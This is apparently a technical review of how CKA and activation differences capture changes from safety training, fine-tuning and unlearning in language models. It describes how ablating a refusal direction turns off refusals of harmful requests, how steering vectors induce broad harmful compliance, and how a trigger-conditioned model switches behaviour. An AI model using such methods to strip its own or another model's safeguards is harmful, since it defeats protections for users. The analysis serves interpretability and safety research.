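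- **Every token as a separate row.** *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) stacks the tokens of all its texts into one matrix. CKA then subtracts a single average over all of them.

When every token is a row, the tokens form groups of their own, and the first token of a text is usually the most extreme. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the length of the first token's activation grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models. This activation contains almost no information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that it points in nearly the same direction for every input.

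Centring over all tokens does little to reduce the influence of a very large first-token activation. Suppose each text has 100 tokens and the first token's activation is 1,000 times as long as the others. Subtracting the overall average shortens it by only about 1%, and the difference between first tokens and all others still makes up more than 99.9% of the variation. Any two models like this would have a CKA close to 1. This may be why Mitra and Kumar's scores for Mistral-7B were close to 1. But they found only 0.65 for CodeLlama-7B and 0.52 for its Python-specialised version, so the effect may depend on the model or on which tokens they matched.

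Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by intervening in LLaMA3 8B. When they removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token, that token's activation stayed at most about twice as long as the other tokens' activations. A single direction then no longer dominated the activations of each text.

Subtracting a separate average at each token position would remove the part of the first token's activation that is the same in every text, along with all other average differences between positions. Comparing prompts at one fixed position has the same effect, but it fails if the activation there is the same for every prompt. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, used 1 − CKA between a layer's input and output to choose which layers to train. For some models, they read the activations at a special token that starts every text. Before the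 first layer, this token's activation is identical for all inputs, so centring reduces it to zeros and the CKA between that layer's input and output is 0. They excluded the first layer because this alone would have made it look like the most important one.

Averaging over tokens creates a different problem when texts vary in length. If the first token's activation has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the first adds a vector of length 100 to the average of a 10-token text and one of length 50 to the average of a 20-token text. Centring removes this contribution completely if all the texts have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, much of the remaining variation reflects text length, and two models could get a high CKA for that reason alone.

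In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that including the first token gave the averages for almost any two words a cosine of about 1.000, so the study left that token out in models that read text from left to right. Even then, CKA between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 was 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained versions and only about 0.014 for trained ones, although nearest-neighbour overlap was higher after training. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this discrepancy to a few neurons with very large activations. Chance similarity is another possible cause, because the study compared at most 48 words in layers with hundreds of neurons, and untrained models may spread their variance over many directions.

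Some neurons have large outputs for every token, so leaving out the first token does not remove them. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of training one model to match another's activations, found that the most active neuron in each of five models was 32 to 83 times as active as the median one. The researchers therefore computed CKA both with all neurons and without the most active 1%. Centring already removes a neuron's output if it is large but constant, so dropping neurons matters when their output also varies a lot between inputs.

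The choice between the last token and an average also depends on whether the text is a prompt or the model's own output. In a prompt, early tokens cannot reflect the words that come later, so averaging can dilute the information in the final tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* compared Qwen3-14B with an image model and found that averaging over the prompt's tokens was no better than using its best late tokens. Averaging over the tokens that Qwen3-14B then generated was better than using any single one, and gave a debiased CKA of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for the prompt average.

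Generated text makes it harder to compare two language models because each model writes something different. Qwen3-14B's score kept rising when averaged over more of its own text, but rose and then fell with text written by another model, OLMo3-7B. If a base model and its tuned version each process their own answers, a low CKA could come from the different wording. *LastOPD* avoids this by giving every model the same texts and comparing the same token positions.

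## Can safety training change a model in ways that CKA misses?

Safety training can change a model in ways that CKA misses. If training adds the same vector to every activation at a layer, CKA between the base and tuned models at that layer is exactly 1, however much the model's behaviour changes. If training adds the vector only to activations for harmful prompts, CKA is still 1 when measured only on harmful prompts.

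The first result holds because centring subtracts the added vector along with the rest of the average. Yet adding such a vector can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added one fixed vector to the activations at one layer of several chat models, which then refused harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous. At the layer where the researchers added the vector, CKA between the altered and unaltered models must be 1. CKA can therefore miss a drastic change in behaviour, but because the researchers altered models that had already been trained, the experiment does not show that safety training causes changes of this kind.

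### Harmful and harmless prompts

Safety training is usually meant to make a model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so it may well move some activations and not others. In this made-up example, the first coordinate is the topic, with 1 for chemistry and −1 for computing. The second is a safety coordinate, and training adds 2 to it for harmful prompts only.

| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
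|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Harmful, computing | −1, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Harmless, chemistry | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Harmless, computing | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

On the harmful prompts alone, safety training moves both activations by the same vector, which centring removes, so CKA is 1. CKA is also 1 on the harmless prompts alone, because their activations don't change. When all four prompts are compared together, the tuned model's centred safety value is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Multiplying the centred tables entry by entry and adding the products gives 16 for the base model with the tuned one, 16 for the base model with itself and 32 for the tuned model with itself. CKA is therefore 16/√(16·32), or about 0.71.

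The scores for the separate groups don't depend on the example being so small. With only two prompts, CKA is 1 for any two models that distinguish them. But if training shifts the activations for 300 harmful prompts all in the same way, CKA on those prompts is still exactly 1, whatever the activations are.

The mixture of prompts also matters. Suppose a fraction f of a larger prompt set is harmful, both topics are equally common in each group, and training adds c to the safety coordinate for harmful prompts. Then

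CKA = 1/√(1 + (f(1 − f)c²)²).

For the same shift of 2, the score depends on the prompt set as follows:

| Share of harmful prompts | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1 |

CKA would barely detect this change on a general-purpose prompt set with a few harmful requests. Even when half the prompts are harmful, small shifts barely lower CKA. A shift of 1, which is as large as the distance between each base activation and the average, gives a CKA of 0.97, while a shift of 4 gives 0.24. Davari and colleagues' proof covers the extreme case, where moving some of the inputs far enough can bring CKA close to 0.

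The score also doesn't depend on which way the harmful prompts moved. If training subtracted 2 from their safety coordinate instead of adding it, CKA on all four prompts would still be 0.71.

### Measuring the shift directly

Leaving out the centring step solves the problem only in special cases. On the two harmful prompts, uncentred alignment between the base and tuned models is 4/√(4·68), or 0.24, which is low enough to reveal the shift. However, the base model's average activation on these prompts is zero, which is unrealistic for a language model. If both models also have a third coordinate that always outputs 10, uncentred alignment rises to within one ten-millionth of a perfect 1. Training has moved the activations as far as before, but the large average activation that the two models share now makes up nearly all of both tables.

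Uncentred alignment also ignores the direction of the shift, so the score would be the same if training subtracted 2 instead of adding it.

A base model and its tuned version have the same neurons, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's on each prompt. In the example, the constant 10 cancels out, leaving an average difference of 2 on the safety coordinate for harmful prompts and zero for harmless ones. The researcher can then see how far the activations shifted, in which direction, and on which prompts. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) projects such differences onto a direction associated with safety. The method does not work for two separately trained models, because their neurons don't correspond.

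### The refusal direction

The best-known direction for such measurements comes from Arditi and colleagues' study. They examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found each model's refusal direction in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at every layer, at each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction.
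2. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones.
3. They tested the resulting vectors on further instructions and kept the one that best turned refusal on and off without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much.

Adding this vector made models refuse harmless requests. To turn refusal off, the researchers removed each activation's component along the vector, at every layer and token. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before this change and far fewer afterwards.

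The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests. Centring therefore preserves it when the prompt set contains both kinds of request, but subtracts the average position along it when the set contains only one. In the four-prompt example, the tuned model's refusal direction is the safety coordinate, and removing that coordinate turns it back into the base model.

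Later research has complicated this account, which *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls "contested". *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two of the complications. One group of researchers found families of directions that can each control refusal. Another found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, with harmfulness visible at the instruction's tokens and refusal at the tokens after it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but adding them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

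Projecting activations onto a single refusal direction can miss part of what training changed. The full average difference between tuned and base activations doesn't require choosing a direction in advance, but it still depends on which token position is used.

### Which prompts safety training moves

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to the four-prompt example. The models it studies take an image and a request, and can answer in words or by marking a point or box on the image. They often refused a harmful request for a written answer but complied when the same request asked for a box. The researchers fine-tuned two models to refuse both kinds of harmful request. In VisionReasoner-7B, this raised refusals of harmful marking requests from 3.9% to 97.4% on one benchmark, and refusals of harmless ones only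 from 0% to 1.3%.

They then measured where the requests lay along a refusal direction, on a scale where 0 is the average for a set of harmless reference prompts and 1 is the average for a harmful set. For marking requests, the average positions in the middle and upper layers were:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReasoner-7B | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
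| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Training moved harmful requests much further than harmless ones, so CKA on a mixture of the two could show the change if it is large compared with the other variation. On harmful requests alone, centring would subtract their average movement, which is the main result in the table. If the researchers recalculated the scale's reference averages for each model, as they did for the directions in their plots, the table's figures also leave out any shift shared by all prompts.

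*SafeSteer* (2026) also found that safety training can leave a model's activations on ordinary prompts nearly unchanged. The study added a refusal direction to a Llama model, then used this modified model as a teacher for another copy of the original. In a two-dimensional projection of last-layer activations on 300 general-purpose prompts, the teacher's activations were far from the original model's, while the student's overlapped almost completely with the original's. The projection could hide movement in other directions, but the result indicates that a model can learn to refuse without the uniform shift that produced refusals in its teacher.

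Weight changes may be selective in a similar way. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites an earlier study in which safety fine-tuning made small weight adjustments that acted mainly on unsafe inputs.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, described the change with a formula that allows for both kinds of shift. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and approximated each layer's tuned activations as

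Wx + b,

where x is the base activation, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. They then looked for the main directions in W − I, which describes how the change depends on the input. In a version trained on example refusals, one direction accounted for nearly all of it in the first ten layers, and more directions became important around layer 20. The largest direction predicted refusal well in later layers, and smaller ones responded to features such as fictional framing.

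These results show that the change depended on the prompt, so CKA could detect at least part of it. But Pan and colleagues' analysis of directions in W − I does not measure the size of the uniform shift, which is (W − I)μ + b, where μ is the base model's average activation.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The clearest evidence of shifts shared by unrelated prompts comes from models trained on a single narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others were trained on harmful advice, on a game in which they had to hide a word, or on lists of numbers that gave them a liking for cats.

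The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations. This average is the mean shift that CKA discards when comparing the two versions at one of those positions.

The average differences contained recognisable information about the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers converted these differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top words at the most informative position were relevant to the training subject. Adding a scaled-up average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to an unrelated request with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

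To test how informative the differences were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained to do. It could also send five prompts to the models. Other agents saw only ordinary answers from the models but could send up to 50 prompts. A separate AI model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or higher) | Detailed description (grade 4 or higher) |
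|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Without them, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The researchers also tested whether the shift affected the models' performance. In each of the fine-tuned model's activations, they replaced the component along the average difference with the base model's component. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data but made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. The result on ordinary text was inconclusive for the third, Gemma 3 1B, because replacing components along other directions also did some harm.

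This is strong evidence that training can leave meaningful information in the average, but weaker evidence that safety training does, because safety training usually draws on more varied data. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data greatly reduced the shift. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Training on a narrow safety dataset in which every answer is a refusal might have effects more like those in the narrow cases, but Minder and colleagues did not test this.

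Average differences can also change behaviour well beyond the training subject. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on insecure code. Adding a multiple of the average difference to the base model made it comply with many unrelated kinds of harmful request.

### Training that acts like an added vector

A single vector can sometimes reproduce most of the effect of fine-tuning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that required it to infer something its training data never stated. In one, the model learned to choose risky or safe options without being told which were which, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned distances from an unnamed city and then had to name the city.

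The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights, on one layer. They recorded the vector that this addition contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For every task they examined this way, almost all pairs of these vectors had cosines close to 1 or −1. The addition therefore moved activations along a single line regardless of the text, although the distance and direction along that line could vary. This variation could lower CKA, whereas adding a constant vector could not.

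Wang and colleagues then replaced the LoRA addition with a constant vector. Vectors extracted from LoRA reproduced some of its effect but generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on the tasks LoRA had learned. For the city task and a similar one about unnamed functions, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so it did not shift every token's representation.

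*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier example that is closer to safety training. The researchers trained GPT-2 medium on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely and rejected ones less likely. Average toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.21, but the weights hardly changed, and the parts of the network that promoted toxic words remained. Training instead produced what the researchers call an "offset", spread over many layers, that moved activations away from the regions where those parts become active.

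Preference training might produce a shared shift partly because of how a language model turns its final activation into token probabilities. The difference in log-probability between two next tokens is the dot product of the final activation with a vector v that depends only on the two tokens. The most direct way to make "Sorry" more likely than "Sure" is therefore to move the activation along the same v for every prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this reasoning to approximate DPO as adding a nearly fixed direction, and notes that the reasoning relies on a local approximation. In practice, training adjusts weights and compares many tokens, so activations for different prompts can move by different amounts and in different directions.

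Long average activations are another possible reason. If training changes a weight matrix by ΔW, it adds ΔWz to the matrix's output for input z. When z is the average μ plus a small deviation d, this equals ΔWμ + ΔWd, and ΔWμ is the same for every input. If μ is much longer than d, ΔWμ can easily dominate, unless ΔW suppresses the direction of μ.

### The average difference and the best constant

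The average difference is not necessarily the constant that best reproduces a change in behaviour. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in image generators that other groups had tuned by reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model to increase a numerical reward. The rewards measured, for example, how well the generators drew requested text or how much people would like the images.

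For each tuned model, the researchers tried to reproduce the improvement by adding constant vectors to the layers of the untouched base model. The vectors differed between layers and between a few stages of image generation, but were identical for every prompt. One set consisted of average activation differences between the tuned and base models. The other was fitted so that the base model's output, its prediction of how to refine a noisy image, matched the tuned model's. The fitting did not use the reward. The two sets recovered these shares of the improvement:

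| Image model and reward | Average differences | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M, requested objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| SD3.5-M, human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, human preference, no penalty for departing from the base model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev, human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

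For text rendering, the fitted constants kept 96% of their improvement without their component along the average differences. A researcher who measured only the average differences would therefore have missed the direction that produced most of the improvement.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) help explain this gap in *First-Order Steering*. They prove that if a weight change is small enough for a linear approximation, the constant that matches its effect on the activations with the smallest average squared error is the average effect over a sample of inputs. That error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between the sampled input activations and Q limits how quickly the effect changes from one activation to another. A constant is therefore a good substitute when the effect hardly depends on the prompt. But this criterion treats errors in all directions equally, whereas the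 rest of the network may amplify some and suppress others. Meral and colleagues fitted their constants to the model's final output, which takes this into account.

The image results show that adding constants to the activations is enough to produce most of the improvement, but they don't show that RL added constants. The tuned models' activations changed by different amounts for different prompts, so their CKA with the base model could still fall below 1. The evidence also comes from image and video generators and does not cover safety training.

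### What a constant vector cannot do

Changing a model's weights can have effects that adding a constant vector at the same layer cannot reproduce. Suppose a layer takes a number x and returns x + F(x), where F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs of 1 and −1, it returns 2 and −1. Doubling the weight on F changes the outputs to 3 and −1. The first output rises by 1 and the second stays the same, so adding the same number to both outputs cannot reproduce the change.

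*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader version of this result. It considers interventions on the activations that can depend on the input, such as multiplying the layer's whole output by a number. Even this is not enough in the example, because it would have to multiply the first output by 1.5 and the second by 1. In the paper's experiments, input-dependent interventions came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning in average accuracy. Because these interventions could vary with the input, their accuracy is not evidence that a constant would do as well.

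Meral and colleagues also tested supervised training that taught an image generator to draw six fictional people it could not draw before. Fitted constants recovered only 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness. A LoRA addition with the same number of parameters, which can respond differently to each input, recovered more. LoRA showed no clear advantage for the RL-tuned models, and the researchers suggest that RL mostly steers a model towards things it can already do. Safety training might do the same if the base model already recognises harmful requests, but it would need more than a constant if it has to teach new distinctions.

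### From a constant shift to different effects in later layers

A constant added at one layer can still affect harmful and harmless prompts differently, because later layers combine it with information about the prompt. Suppose the first layer of the base model in the four-prompt example has three coordinates: topic, harm (1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones) and a trigger that is always 0. Training raises the trigger to 1 for every prompt.

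The next layer copies the topic value and adds the harm and trigger values together. If the sum is above 1, the refusal value is twice the excess, and otherwise it is 0.

| Prompt | First layer, base | First layer, tuned | Next layer, base | Next layer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Harmful, computing | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 2 |
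| Harmless, chemistry | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Harmless, computing | −1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

CKA between the base and tuned models is 1 at the first layer and 0.71 at the second. The second layer's activations are the same as in the original four-prompt example, even though training treated every prompt alike. A score of 1 at one layer therefore doesn't rule out selective changes in later layers.

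Attention can have the same effect. At each token, a Transformer computes a query and compares it with a key for each token it can attend to, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match well. Adding a vector to the last token's activation changes its query and improves the match with some keys more than others, so the vector's effect depends on the words in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this in a model trained to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Adding the same vector to the last token of every prompt produced the right choice for nearly all new prompts of the same kind, with or without the trigger. When they replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those of the unaltered model, the trigger stopped working. They consider this evidence preliminary, and the model failed a harder test in which it had to report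 that it had a trigger.

The image generators offer a more detailed example. In SD3.5-M, each part of an image can attend both to other parts of the image and to the words of the prompt. Meral and colleagues show that if every word's key moves by the same vector δ and the rest stays fixed, the odds that an image part attends to the words rather than the image are multiplied by

exp(q·δ/√d),

where q is the image part's query and d is the number of entries in it. If two image parts initially divide their attention equally, but q·δ/√d is 1 for one and −1 for the other, their attention to the words becomes 73% and 27%. The model's normalisation steps make the movement of the keys less uniform than this in practice.

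To check that the improvement reached the image this way, the researchers kept the added constants but made the image parts use the words' keys and contents from the unaltered base model. Only 20.5% of the improvement in text rendering and 10.5% of the improvement in human preference remained.

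## What do before-and-after studies of trained models support?

Before-and-after studies show that further training can greatly change how a model arranges its inputs, and that supervised training tends to change it more than reinforcement learning does. They offer little direct evidence about safety training, because most examined models trained for other purposes.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* trained models on reasoning problems, which weakened their refusals. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, trained models to lose specific knowledge. *RL's Razor* compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tracked how training on maths or code affected behaviours such as refusal and truthfulness. None of the four compared a model with a safety-trained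 version of itself. They also used different measures:

| Training | Inputs compared | Measure | Can it detect a shift shared by all inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions, separately | CKA | No |
| Reasoning problems | Harmful requests | Movement along a safety direction | Only along that direction |
| Removing knowledge | Texts to forget, texts to keep, unrelated texts | CKA | No |
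| Removing knowledge | The same texts | Movement of the average activation | Only along two directions |
| A new task | Wikipedia paragraphs | Centred neighbourhood score | No |
| Maths or code | Texts showing opposite behaviours | Distance between two groups' averages | No |

### Reasoning training that weakened refusals

The study of reasoning training fine-tuned the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which already had safety training, on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in maths, code and general reasoning. The solutions included long reasoning traces but no harmful content. On 300 harmful requests, the share of answers that a judge model rated as harmful rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

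To locate the change, the researchers compared each model before and after this training, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. They computed the CKA distance, 1 − CKA, for the 300 harmful requests and again for 300 ordinary instructions, then divided the first distance by the second. They interpreted a ratio above 1 as change specific to safety. These are some of the results:

| Model and layer | CKA, harmful | CKA, harmless | Ratio of distances |
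|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

The researchers concluded that safety decisions took place in layers 20–26 of the 3B model and layers 15–19 of the 7B model. They dismissed the high ratios in the early layers as noise because both distances there were tiny. The last layers changed most, but the changes affected harmless instructions about as much as harmful requests in the 3B model, and more than harmful requests in the 7B model.

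The ratio of 2.27 shows that training changed the relationships among the harmful requests more than those among the ordinary instructions. Because the researchers centred each set of prompts separately, the ratio cannot reflect the average movement of the harmful requests or a change in the distance between harmful and harmless prompts.

That could indicate weakened refusals, for example if the model had begun to treat some harmful requests differently from others. But the two sets also differ in topic, wording and variety. Chance similarity could affect the ratio too, since the study describes no correction for it. If the data were Gaussian, with participation ratios of 20 for the harmful set and 100 for the harmless set, the same true change in both would produce a ratio of about 1.4.

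The researchers gave several models similar training without making them less safe, but the study reports no CKA for these models. Harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B, from 34.0% to 30.7% in Ministral 3 3B, and slightly in two runs of Qwen2.5-14B. Computing the ratio for these models would be a useful check. If their ratios had similar peaks, the peaks in the 3B and 7B models would have little to do with lost refusals.

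### Movement along a safety direction

The researchers also measured how far training moved the activations along a safety direction. To find this direction, they paired 520 harmful requests with a fixed refusal and with a compliant answer, then subtracted the average activation for the compliant versions from the average for the refusals. They projected the difference between the tuned and original models' activations onto this direction, where a negative result means movement towards compliance.

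Over the 300 harmful requests, the average movement along the safety direction in the 7B model's selected layers was −7.08. CKA on the same requests could not detect this average, only differences between individual requests' movements, because centring removes the mean shift.

Among the roughly 100 requests whose harmfulness score changed, the rank correlation between movement and change in score was 0.48 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model. The researchers conclude that requests that moved further from safety also became more likely to get harmful answers. But they don't specify which model's score they subtracted from the other's. Movement towards compliance has a negative sign, so if a positive change in score means a more harmful answer, the positive correlations imply the opposite of their conclusion.

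In the 3B model, the overall average movement was only −0.013, even though harmful answers doubled. The averages for individual layers ranged from about −1.0 to 0.7 and nearly cancelled out, so these changes don't show up in the overall average.

The researchers found stronger evidence that the direction matters by repeating the training with a penalty on movement along it. The 7B model's rate of harmful answers fell to 11.3%, slightly below the original rate. For the 3B model, penalising layers 20–26 lowered the rate only to 18.7%, but extending the penalty to layers 19–32 lowered it to 10.0%.

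The size of the movement is still a poor measure of lost safety by itself. In the last three layers of the 7B model, the average was about −104 both with and without the penalty, even though the penalty restored refusals. On the 3B model, the harmful-answer rate was 10.3% at a penalty strength of 0.05, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. There is no obvious reason for a medium strength to work so much worse than a weaker or stronger one, so the results may also vary considerably between training runs.

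### What the probes add

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. One set of probes in the same study distinguished the harmful requests from the ordinary instructions with about 98% accuracy both before and after the reasoning training. The tuned models therefore still represented the two types of prompt differently enough for a classifier to separate them. The CKA scores could not show this, because each score covered only one type of prompt.

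Other probes predicted whether the model would refuse each of the 300 harmful requests. Before the training, probes in the selected layers did better than always guessing "refuse". Afterwards, probes in every layer did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers concluded that the models still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on this.

This second result is weaker than it sounds. The original 3B model complied with only about 26 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" would be right about 91% of the time. At the first layer where the probe beat this baseline, its accuracy was 92.3% against 91.7%, a difference of about two requests. The probes' accuracy also fell to the baseline, which the paper's introduction mistakenly describes as the refusal rate falling to chance. The tuned models still refused about 80% and 75% of the harmful requests.

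The probes may also have been applied too early, at the last token of the prompt. The original models never wrote a marked reasoning section before answering, but the tuned 3B and 7B models did so for 46% and 60% of the harmful requests. About 40% of the answers that followed such a section were harmful, compared with 1.9% and 4.2% of the other answers. If a model decides whether to comply during this reasoning, its activations at the last prompt token may not yet represent the decision. CKA at that token would then miss the decision too.

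### Unlearning and the survival of knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Xu and colleagues tested whether it removes the knowledge or only stops the model from using it. In their main experiments, they trained Yi-6B to forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. They then briefly trained it again, a step they call relearning, to see whether its performance would return.

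They distinguish four outcomes. Forgetting is catastrophic if the model also gets much worse on material it was supposed to keep, and reversible if relearning nearly restores its accuracy on the material it was supposed to forget. The original accuracy was 78.9% on the material to forget and 65.5% on the material to keep. Examples of the four outcomes are:

| Outcome | Accuracy after unlearning (forget, keep) | Accuracy after relearning (forget, keep) |
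|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | 46.5%, 59.4% | 79.5%, 65.1% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 9.1%, 6.2% | 80.0%, 65.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 0.0%, 0.0% | 2.1%, 1.8% |
| Irreversible, not catastrophic | 27.8%, 51.4% | 31.5%, 53.5% |

Unlearning aims for the last outcome, but Xu and colleagues call their examples of it only "seemingly irreversible". In this example, relearning used unrelated text, and accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep had still fallen by 14 points. In the main experiments, relearning with a tenth of the forgotten material restored much of the lost performance.

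Xu and colleagues computed double-centred linear CKA between the original model and its later versions. After one round of unlearning, CKA on the forgotten material was close to 1 in every layer. After 100 rounds at a high learning rate, it fell close to zero in most layers and did not recover with relearning. They conclude that a high CKA indicates reversible forgetting.

For a given model and method, CKA may well usefully indicate how much damage training has done. But a high score doesn't show that the knowledge is still there. Suppose one coordinate of a layer represents topic, with values of 3 and −3, and another represents a piece of knowledge, with values of 1 and −1. If the two are unrelated and training sets the second coordinate to zero for every input, that layer loses the knowledge, but the CKA between its original and trained versions is still 0.994. Abstracts and code differ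 in many ways that a model can represent without knowing the particular documents.

The best comparison would be with a model trained without the material. If that model's CKA with the original model were also close to 1, a high CKA after unlearning would not be evidence of hidden knowledge. Xu and colleagues note that retraining large language models for this purpose is too expensive.

Relearning is better evidence, but it depends on the data. After one set of 100 unlearning rounds had reduced accuracy on the forgotten material to 0%, relearning had these effects:

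| Relearning data, as a share of the forgotten set's size | Forgotten material | Material to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Relearning from the forgotten material could simply teach the model that material again. In some experiments, relearning raised accuracy to 83.8%, above the original 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had helped the model organise its representations, but extra training on the same texts is a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning the original model on those texts would help to decide between these explanations.

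The recovery from unrelated text is more convincing, because that text did not contain the missing material. But accuracy on abstracts and code also depends on general language skill, which catastrophic forgetting damages too, so some of the recovery could come from regaining that skill rather than from remembering the documents.

### The average activation after unlearning

Xu and colleagues also measured how far the average activation moved, which is useful because CKA ignores mean shifts. They projected the mean shift onto the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most, then averaged the length of the projection over layers. This captures part of what centring removes, but neither this measure nor CKA would detect a mean shift perpendicular to both directions.

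In Yi-6B, the distance separated recoverable cases from unrecoverable ones before any relearning. It works less well across models and methods, as these results for the forgotten material show. Gradient ascent trains a model to be worse at predicting the material, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises it for producing the material.

| Model and method | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
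|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent, low learning rate | 11.5 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent, high learning rate | 133 | 0.05% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent, low learning rate | 25.9 | 75.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, low learning rate | 2.6 | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO, high learning rate | 1.3 | 20.6% | 43.6% |

Qwen3-14B's average activation moved ten times as far as Llama's did under gradient ascent, yet Qwen3-14B remained accurate while Llama lost all its accuracy. Typical activation sizes differ between models, so the same distance can be a large change in one model and a small change in another. Even within Llama, the version whose average moved less recovered less. A distance threshold chosen for one model and method may therefore fail for another.

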